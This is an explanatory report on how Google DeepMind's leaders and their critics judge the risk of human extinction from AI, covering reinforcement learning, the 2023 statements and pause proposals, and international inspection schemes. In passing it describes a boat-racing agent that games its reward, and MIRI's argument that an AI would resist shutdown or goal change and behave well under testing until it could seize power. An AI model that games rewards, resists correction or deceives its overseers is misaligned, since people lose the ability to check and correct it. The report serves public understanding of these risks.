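# What Google DeepMind's reinforcement-learning leaders say about the dangers of AI

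## The people, their field and the two ends of the debate

Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. The laboratory became known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. Hassabis, Legg and David Silver, who led the laboratory's reinforcement-learning research for many years, all treat human extinction through AI as a possibility people should take seriously. All three also work on building the systems that might cause it. Much of what they say about the danger makes sense only with some knowledge of how reinforcement learning works.

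### How reinforcement learning works

A small robot stands in a corridor three squares long, with a charging dock just past the third square. The robot is the *agent*. At each moment its sensors supply an *observation*, here the square it is on, and it takes an *action*, a step left or right. Stepping into the dock brings a *reward* of 1, and every other step brings 0. The *reward function* is the rule that produces those numbers. The robot's *policy* is how it picks an action in each square, which is random at first. Its *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead from each square, with reward counting for a tenth less for every step of delay.

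All the estimates begin at zero. The robot wanders until it happens to step from the third square into the dock. After each step it corrects the estimate for the square it has just left:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward + 0.9 × estimate for the next square − old estimate)

So the third square's estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the robot steps from the second square to the third, it earns no reward, but the third square's estimate of 0.5 raises the second square's from 0 to 0.225. Over repeated trips, the increases spread back from the dock, square by square. If the policy shifts towards steps with higher estimated value, the estimates settle near 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the robot heads straight for the dock, though nobody programmed the route.

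Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, invented this method, which is called temporal-difference learning. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he explained it to Dwarkesh Patel using chess. Capturing a piece raises the player's predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move, long before the game ends. The same method could in principle help an agent work towards a reward ten years away. Besides the policy and the value function, Sutton's standard agent has a part that turns raw sensation into a sense of the current situation, and a model of the world that predicts what each action will lead to. On his account, the agent learns mostly from watching consequences rather than from the reward, which is a small part of the data.

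But the reward determines the goal this knowledge serves, and "the reward function is arbitrary", as Sutton told Patel. A chess program might be rewarded for winning, and a squirrel for getting nuts. The learning procedure works equally well with a wise reward function or a foolish one, and much of the safety debate depends on this.

### How it became DeepMind's signature

The board game Go is a much harder version of the corridor, since a player may make a hundred or more moves before finding out whether they were any good. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Expert commentators were sure that its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move proved key to its victory. AlphaGo started from records of human games, which its successors did not use. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing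 against itself, and MuZero mastered many games without knowing the rules at the start. According to Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Silver was central to all of this work and later worked with the team behind AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver concluded from these programs that a system has to learn from what actually happens to surpass human knowledge. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn to predict human text. Developers then adjust them with a kind of reinforcement learning in which people often rate the answers. Reinforcement-learning purists object, Kahn explains, that human raters would probably have given move 37 a thumbs-down. On this view, a system rewarded for approval cannot get far beyond what its judges already understand.

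That seems right, but experts who cannot tell a brilliant move from a blunder may also be unable to tell a harmless plan from a harmful one. In Go this did no damage, because the final score showed whether the move had worked and nothing outside the game was at stake.

### Who holds which post

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Google announced the reorganisation on 5 August in a post, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it as senior vice president. He oversees the Gemini models and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

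Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a note to staff in which Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He made his proposals before August 2026 while in daily charge of a leading laboratory, and has made later ones with a great deal of influence there but no day-to-day control.

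Legg, the other co-founder in this story, has for some years held the title of chief AGI scientist.

Silver knew Hassabis from university and was among DeepMind's first employees. He left in January 2026, after a sabbatical, to build Ineffable Intelligence, and he remains a professor at University College London. The company's stated goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across most intellectual work. Kahn reports that the company was formed in November 2025 and that Silver became a director on 16 January 2026.

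This report includes Sutton, who never led DeepMind, because he supervised Silver's doctorate and co-wrote with him a proposal for rewards that users can adjust. Sutton and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. It would be a mistake to attribute Sutton's opinions about the future of humanity to Silver or the laboratory.

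### What can go wrong with a reward

*Alignment* is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Reinforcement learning can fail at this in at least two ways, and the difference between them matters for nearly every proposal the DeepMind leaders have made.

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. In a well-known case published in 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing video game. They used the game's score as the reward, expecting that a high score would mean a good race. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored human players by about a fifth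 on average.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the reward function is correct. The agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a simple platform game in which the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent had kept its skill at jumping over obstacles but was using it to go right rather than to reach the coin.

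A better scoring rule would have fixed the problem in the boat example but not in the coin example, where the scoring rule was already correct.

### Four questions

Anyone who speaks in public about extinction from AI answers four questions, or avoids them:

1. How grave is the danger?
2. What would cause it?
3. Is a technical solution in sight?
4. Who should do what now?

These questions are worth separating because people who agree on one often disagree on another. Someone who thinks the danger is enormous may still press ahead because they believe a solution is close. Others may expect machines to overtake humans and see no danger in that.

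### Alarm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, holds the starkest view. *The Problem*, which MIRI put online in December 2024, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in. The institute's research leadership would put the probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, a figure based on considered judgement rather than calculation.

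MIRI's explanation of the danger starts with Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which keeps trying to win and finds another plan when an opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that any AI able to finish long, complicated tasks in a messy world must be similarly persistent, whether or not it has anything like feelings. Being switched off or having its goal replaced would get in the way of almost any goal such a system had, while more resources and control would help. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence with goals that leave humans out would push them aside without malice, much as builders clear weeds from a site.

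MIRI's researchers divide the alignment problem into choosing the right goal, which they call outer alignment, and getting any chosen goal into the system, which they call inner alignment. They consider inner alignment more fundamental and think the field is nowhere near solving it. Developers train a neural network rather than design its inner workings, so they select for behaviour and get whatever goals happen to produce it. The main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured only one thing in humans, passing on their genes, but humans came to want sweet and fatty food, a craving that was a decent guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

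A fair objection to the analogy is that developers can at least try to look inside their systems, notice a problem and retrain them, which evolution could not do. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. On testing, it replies that an AI with no real chance to seize power may behave well whether or not it is friendly, since behaving well until it gets that chance is an obvious strategy. Tests in safe conditions would then reveal little about how the AI would act once it could seize power, and a failure at that point would leave nobody to learn from it. This reply is hard to refute or confirm for the same reason, and a reader's estimate of the risk will depend a lot on how much weight they give to such an argument.

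On what to do, MIRI is unusually concrete. It wants a worldwide halt until there is a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to that end, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main terms:

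- The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring above 10²².
- Owners of clusters larger than 16 top-end AI chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, would have to move them into monitored facilities.
- Research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training methods, would fall under restriction or an outright ban. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could go on.
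- The United States and China would govern the scheme by unanimous consent, and as a last resort signatories could use targeted cyber or military force against a project that defied it.

These limits would stop developers from using as much computation on new models as they already have on the most advanced ones. By 2025 about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had each used more than 10²⁵ operations, more than ten times the cap.

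### Dismissal

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and says they have left some teenagers depressed. He advises people to ignore the chief executives of AI companies, who gain from exaggerating their products' power. He also says current tools reason poorly and will not lead to human-level AI for quite a while.

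That last claim looks weaker now, but LeCun's case does not depend on it. In a conversation with Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he denies that humans will lose control as a result. He expects AI systems to work like a staff of diligent research assistants, some of them smarter than the scientist in charge, and says "we will still be their boss".

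His technical reason, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, is that engineers will build future systems around explicit objectives with guardrails included, which would make them safe by construction. He compares this to how careful engineering and regulation made air travel safe. This does answer the third question, but it is open to both of the failures described above. Someone has to write the guardrail correctly, the step that failed in the boat race, and the system has to acquire the guardrail as written, the step that failed in the coin game. The comparison also assumes that early failures are survivable, since aviation became safe partly because investigators studied many crashes. The remark about chief executives has some force against Hassabis and Silver but none against MIRI, which has no AI products to sell.

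Sutton agrees with LeCun that the fear is misplaced, but on almost nothing else about it. He thinks people who predict doom are "out of line" (BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*). Yet he fully expects AI to take over from humanity, or at least from humans who have not merged with it. He gave Patel an argument in four steps. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that could decide how the world should run. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions. They will not stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

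MIRI could accept nearly all of this. It and Sutton disagree about the first step, which a treaty between the United States and China would attempt to change, and about whether the result would be bad. Sutton opposes such an attempt on principle. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, Sutton (2026), *The future of AI*, he warns against centralised control based on fear and wants people to greet AI with courage and pride as the next big step in the development of the universe. He has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, in remarks covered by Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He told an audience in Singapore that the arrival of superintelligent agents, which he put several decades away, would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

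Sutton was more guarded with Patel, conceding that succession could turn out well or badly. Even if the four steps are sound, they show only that AI will end up with power, not what it will do with it. Patel pressed him on this, saying that Nazis were human too and nobody would feel calm about handing the future to a generation of them just because they were kin. He suggested giving AI sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, then offered his own principle that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is a significant concession, because if people are free to refuse to be succeeded, succession is not inevitable.

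## The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The initial signatories were more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including Hassabis, Legg and Silver.

### Why it was so short

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the statement. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave a similar account to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, saying that many people in AI worried in private but believed only "a handful of doomers" felt the same way. The organisers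 first showed the text to a few eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak more freely. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed it.

In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers say they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the danger seriously. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who expects colleagues to sneer keeps quiet, and the colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can end that silence, even if the signatories agree on little else.

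This is also why the text had to be short. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, and he wanted signatures from people who disagreed about both the nature of the danger and the remedy. He also said that longer statements give people small details to object to, in a remark quoted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023).

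### Who signed

Hassabis is third on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories, after Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is listed as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Legg is listed as its chief AGI scientist and co-founder, and Silver as professor of computer science at "Google DeepMind and UCL". Suleyman, the other co-founder, was by then running Inflection AI and signed as its chief executive. About sixty signatories are listed with a DeepMind title, including the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and two leaders of alignment teams, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving. The Center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

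The press release singles out Silver as a scientist behind AlphaGo and Andrew Barto as an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton, the textbook's other author, is not among the several hundred signatories the Center displays. His absence is weak evidence of his views, since people leave open letters unsigned for many reasons, including not being asked.

### What a signer affirms

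Anyone who signs the sentence affirms that AI could cause human extinction, that people can reduce the risk, and that doing so belongs in the same class as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. These claims are substantive enough that LeCun could hardly sign the sentence without changing his mind.

The statement is about priority, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a signer puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, more than any serious estimate of deaths from Covid-19. That signer can rank AI with pandemics while thinking extinction very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who expect extinction unless governments step in, signed the same statement.

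Signers could disagree just as widely about the cause. Some may have been thinking of misaligned agents, and others of terrorists with an AI-designed virus. They did not have to say whether the danger was five years away or fifty, or whether they preferred treaties, licences or technical research as the remedy, and signing did not commit them to stop building AI systems.

### The 2023 pause letter

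Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance.

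Hassabis refused to sign the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Legg and Silver are not among the prominent signatories, and neither seems to have said why. Working at DeepMind did not rule out signing, since Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist there and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is on the list reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*.

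Hassabis explained himself to Sebastian Mallaby, whose book about him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026. WilliamKiely, in *WilliamKiely's Shortform*, reproduces the passage at length. Hassabis had two main objections:

- A pause that bound only the people who signed would be useless. The whole world would have to stop, including China, and he asked who would have monitored it.
- A pause might make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a gifted programmer in a parents' garage would have the power of a data centre at home, and the race would involve "random actors" instead of a few leading laboratories whose heads all know each other.

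The objection about monitoring seems right to me as far as six months in 2023 goes.

The signers asked for verification and for every key developer to take part, but did not describe a way to check. The argument about the garage is weaker because it depends on a ten-year pause, when the signers asked for at least six months, and on hardware improving without restriction in the meantime. A pause could also include hardware controls, as in MIRI's draft treaty.

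Mallaby argues for urgent regulation in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), but he thought Hassabis had a point in refusing to sign the letter. He notes that Yudkowsky also refused, because Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little. In May, Hassabis and Yudkowsky both signed the 22-word statement.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published another statement on 22 October 2025, nearly as short as the Center's but much more demanding. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Silver's company, which aims to build superintelligence, was founded the following month.

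Five current Google DeepMind employees, but nobody from the corporate leadership, had signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Hassabis had therefore not signed, and neither had Legg if "leadership" has its ordinary meaning. Silver had not yet formally left and could be one of the five, since the Institute gives only the number of employees who signed. Neither Hassabis nor Legg seems to have publicly explained why he didn't sign. Hassabis's argument against the 2023 letter is not necessarily his reason, because the demands in the two texts differ.

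About sixty people from DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, but five signed the later call for a halt. The counts are not strictly comparable, and some people may have changed their minds or moved elsewhere. Still, the drop suggests that many people who consider reducing the risk of extinction a global priority are unwilling to call for a halt to the work that might cause it.

### How likely they think it is

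Hassabis has repeatedly declined to put a number on the risk. On the podcast *Hard Fork* in early 2024, he pointed out that Hinton and LeCun disagree, which he took to show that nobody knows. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* records him calling it "nonsense" to give a probability. He said only that the risk was non-zero and that people should research it carefully well before AGI arrives. Google DeepMind's chief AI officer used nearly the same words in August 2026, in Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*.

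This is partly reasonable, because there are no past superintelligences from which to work out a frequency, and a figure such as 12 per cent would suggest a precision that nobody has. But disagreement among experts is a reason to give a wide range rather than no estimate. Someone who gave equal weight to one expert at 20 per cent and another at zero would arrive at 10 per cent. "Non-zero" also conveys very little, since it applies even to very unlikely events, such as an asteroid strike next Tuesday.

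Hassabis went further with Mallaby, telling him that he suspected the risk was "significant" but thought things would go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly". He called himself a cautious optimist. These remarks amount to rough probabilities. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that in a July 2026 essay, which also raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown, he wrote that the world was not giving itself that time. If he meant both remarks, he has less reason for optimism than "cautious optimist" suggests.

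His later comments contain no estimate either. That same month, according to Marquez's *Nadie sabe con certeza qué va a ocurrir* (2026), he said that nobody knows for certain what will happen and warned of losing control of AI. In his most recent dated remark, from a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, is frightening. Sina covered the conversation on 15 November 2026 in *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学*.

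There is much less evidence of Silver's views. He appears never to have published a probability, and his clearest dated statement on extinction is still his signature of May 2023. It shows that he took the possibility seriously then, but not how likely he thought it was or whether he has changed his estimate since. Legg has been more willing than either of them to give figures.

### Whether signing achieved anything

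On the day of publication, Meyer argued that the statement's lack of detail had helped to attract the heads of the laboratories, because they could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. The linguist Emily Bender objected that talk of extinction distracted from the harm that companies were already doing.

Later events mostly support Meyer's point about the lack of commitment. The laboratories went on to train far more capable systems, and this broke no promise because they had made none. Krueger himself told the Canadian parliamentarians that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk.

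The complaint, though, describes the motives of only some signers. Hinton had quit his job at Google, and Barto was a retired professor. If Krueger is right about the taboo, academics took some risk by signing. Signing had a drawback even for chief executives, because campaigners could now quote the statement against them. In 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the proposed prohibition as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its developers, has a "significant chance" of causing extinction. The 22-word statement contains no such estimate, though Hassabis did use the word "significant" with Mallaby.

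Hassabis told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea, which he associated with LeCun, that there was no risk at all. LeCun was sure that a safe way to build AI existed and that engineers would therefore use it. Hassabis replied that nobody yet knew what the safe way was, and that even if LeCun built AI correctly, nothing would stop half the world from building it the wrong way. This last point is equally a problem for Hassabis, because DeepMind's own caution would not stop a careless rival.

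In his view the statement achieved its purpose, because anyone who cited LeCun to dismiss the subject would now hear that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories thought it worth discussing, and governments could join that discussion. Some evidence supports this. When a reporter raised extinction at the White House that week, nobody laughed, and *AI #14*, a newsletter published at the time, treats this as a change. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. Two months later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

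It is hard to tell how much of this the statement caused. Roose reports that Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had met President Biden earlier in May to discuss regulation, so governments were paying attention before the statement appeared. There is much better evidence that it made the subject respectable than that it changed what any laboratory did.

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories had gone further than the 2023 statement by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). One of them was Anca Dragan, who had signed the 2023 statement as a professor at Berkeley and now heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

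## Hassabis's calls for international bodies and a conditional pause

The 2023 statement left open who should do what about the risk of extinction. That October, Hassabis began calling for international bodies to assess the evidence on AI, carry out joint research and inspect what others were building. By January 2026 he was also saying he would back a pause if everyone else joined it. He made these proposals while running one of the companies racing to build AGI, and critics have asked how much they are worth coming from him.

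### Three models for an international body

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world should take the risk from AI as seriously as climate change and must not respond to it as slowly. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted to start with an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and also hoped for equivalents of CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

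The IPCC assesses existing evidence and does no research itself. Hundreds of scientists review the published studies and state how confident they are in each finding. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for their governments to dispute it later. An AI counterpart would report on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park and Yoshua Bengio chairs, already does something similar. But climate scientists publish most of their evidence, while much of the best evidence about frontier models (the most capable of their time) is inside the companies that build them, so an AI panel would depend on what those companies chose to share. Agreement about the evidence also may not lead to action. The IPCC was founded in 1988, and Hassabis uses climate change as an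 example of how badly countries cooperate.

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to do joint research, partly because none of them could afford the machines alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. In 2023 Hassabis wanted a CERN for AI safety. By 2026 he was describing a much bigger project in which the world's best researchers would take the last steps to AGI together. A safety institute could work alongside the companies, but a joint AGI project would have to replace their most advanced work, or it would be one more competitor. It also could not safely publish everything, because people who wanted to misuse AGI could then learn how to build it.

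IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, put seals and cameras on stores of it, and compare what they find with what each country has declared. Governments set up the agency in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby explained how a similar bargain might work for AI. Countries that joined would let inspectors monitor the large clusters of chips that developers need to train powerful models. They would also agree not to release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter. In return, they would get access to powerful models and could adapt them to their own languages and cultures.

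Only an inspection agency could tell whether a laboratory was keeping to a pause.

### From Paris to Stanford

By February 2025, when governments met in Paris for another AI summit, Hassabis was already pessimistic about international agreement. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do".

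In January 2026, a shortage of memory chips and other components was slowing the industry down. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", Hassabis said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A few days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to do the same.

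Hassabis replied "I think so", in an exchange quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. He said he had always dreamed of an international CERN for the final steps to AGI, with philosophers, social scientists and economists working alongside technologists. But he set a stricter condition than Chang's, saying that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

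He repeated the point at Davos in a debate with Dario Amodei, the head of the rival laboratory Anthropic. The World Economic Forum later released the debate as a podcast. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. He was sure that the best minds working together could solve the technical safety problem, which he called "very tractable" given enough time. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that an organisation like CERN was "a million years from where we are".

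At a summit in Delhi in February, he described two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, in which bad actors use a beneficial technology to cause harm. The second comes from the systems themselves, which will be more useful as they become more autonomous but may also do things "that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them" (Deccan Chronicle, *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*). Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are both risks of the second kind. He doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for what was coming and again called for minimum international standards.

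A slowdown would help against misuse by giving defenders time, for instance to repair software before criminals get a model that can break into it. It would help against unintended behaviour only if researchers used the time to find a solution, because even a careful laboratory can misjudge the goals of a system it builds.

Hassabis gives his fullest account of the race in a conversation with Jonathan Levin, president of Stanford University, that McDowell (2026) published in June. He said that with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, where the best scientists could criticise each other's ideas and test every step. AGI might have taken ten years longer to arrive, he said, but researchers could have spun off specialised systems in the meantime, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, so the public would not have had to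 wait for the benefits.

Chatbots ended that plan. Hassabis had not expected systems to learn language so well from the internet alone, without acting in the world. Their success turned AI into a commercial product that companies could improve with engineering and money. He said there are now two races, one between companies, for which it is "pretty life or death", and another between countries, mainly the United States and China.

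He called this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the example below, two laboratories can each be careful or fast. The scores are invented, with Lab A's given first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A scores 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A scores 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both are therefore fast and score 1, though they would each have scored 3 if both had been careful.

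Hassabis thought escaping this would take some form of urgent government involvement. He also thought ordinary regulation would be too slow, since rules from two years earlier would almost certainly address the wrong thing. He said even the leading scientists would not agree on a short list of the checks AI needs.

### The argument in four steps

Taken together, these remarks make an argument:

1. The danger crosses borders.
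2. Competition leaves developers less time to be careful.
3. No laboratory can usefully slow down alone.
4. So coordination has to come first.

The claim about borders is clearly right. A criminal can use a model made in any country, and borders would not contain a system that escaped its makers' control. But that doesn't mean every country has to be part of the solution. Mallaby told Goldsmith that most large computing clusters are in the United States and that those elsewhere depend on American chips and equipment, or on suppliers that would give in to American pressure. He thinks only China could build a separate supply. If he is right, a solution would in practice have to involve the American and Chinese governments rather than "the whole world."

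That makes Hassabis's condition less far-fetched than it sounds, though neither government was close to meeting it. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in Delhi, said the Trump administration firmly opposed global governance of AI, according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026).

There is good evidence that competition makes AI companies less careful, some of it from Google's own conduct, described below. This step also assumes that more time would be enough, which is less well supported. At Davos, Hassabis justified his confidence mainly by his belief in human ingenuity, while MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. The ten extra years in his CERN plan might be plenty if Hassabis is right about how tractable the problem is, but far too few if MIRI is right.

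The third step is true only in the sense that one laboratory's pause would not stop the race. Hassabis seems to have meant this when the BBC asked him in Delhi whether he could slow down and he answered that his company was only one participant among many. But a laboratory can still do useful things by itself, such as holding back a model until outsiders have tested it or deciding not to release open weights.

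Amodei faced the same problem at Davos. He expected AI to outdo humans at everything within a year or two, wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected, and asked why the industry couldn't slow down to that timetable. "Well, you could just slow down", said Minton Beddoes. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work it out.

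Mallaby would do nearly the opposite, offering China chips if its laboratories stopped releasing open-weight models that terrorists could use. He supported the American controls on chip exports when they began in 2022, but he told Goldsmith that the American lead had since shrunk to perhaps six months. Goldsmith objected that the controls were meant to slow China down, not to stop it. Mallaby had been inclined to think such a lead too short to make the United States much safer, but he granted Goldsmith's point and conceded that six months might be long enough for the country to repair its computer systems before China had a model that could attack them. If a lead of a few months is enough, American laboratories could slow down a little without China's agreement, though Hassabis says that slowing down without it would be no use.

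The claim that coordination must come first is the hardest part of the conclusion to defend. The earlier steps show only that ending the race takes coordination. A laboratory can take easy precautions now while pressing for an agreement, and those precautions may give rivals a reason to trust it.

A laboratory that waits for coordination may also be waiting for a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. A lesser scare has already had some effect. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. According to Mallaby, an American administration that had not wanted to discuss regulation turned "on a dime", and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to raise the matter at a summit with China's president, Xi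 Jinping.

### Could anyone check?

When Hassabis refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, he asked who would have monitored the pause, a question that also applies to the pause he said he would support.

If inspectors catch a fast laboratory with probability *q* and impose a penalty *p*, being fast lowers its score by *q* × *p* on average. With the invented scores, being careful is always the better choice once *q* × *p* is greater than 1. A penalty just above 1 is enough if inspectors catch every offender, but it has to exceed 4, the entire value of winning, if they catch one in four.

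Goldsmith doubts that inspection would work. He argues that the nuclear treaty has a fairly simple subject, yet some countries stayed out and built weapons. An AI agreement might have to cover chips, data, data centres, know-how and models, nearly all of which have legitimate uses. Inspectors would need extensive access to private companies in both countries, and the agreement would somehow have to bind everyone else too. He finds it inconceivable that governments could set this up in the foreseeable future.

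Mallaby answered that giving up would be defeatist when the threat is so serious, and that an imperfect system is better than none. He also pointed out that manufacturing advanced chips and running them in large clusters are physical choke points.

The choke points answer part of the objection. A cluster big enough to train a leading model needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of verifying the pause Chang described, which covered the development of bigger models. A halt to research would be much harder to verify. Better training methods let developers get the same results from fewer chips, and a team can work on such methods almost anywhere. Over time, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this by also restricting the research,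 which is the hardest part to verify.

The nuclear comparison also fails once a model exists, because a thief can copy a model, unlike enriched uranium, in the time it takes to transfer a file. An agency could monitor the making of powerful models but would have little hope of tracking stolen copies.

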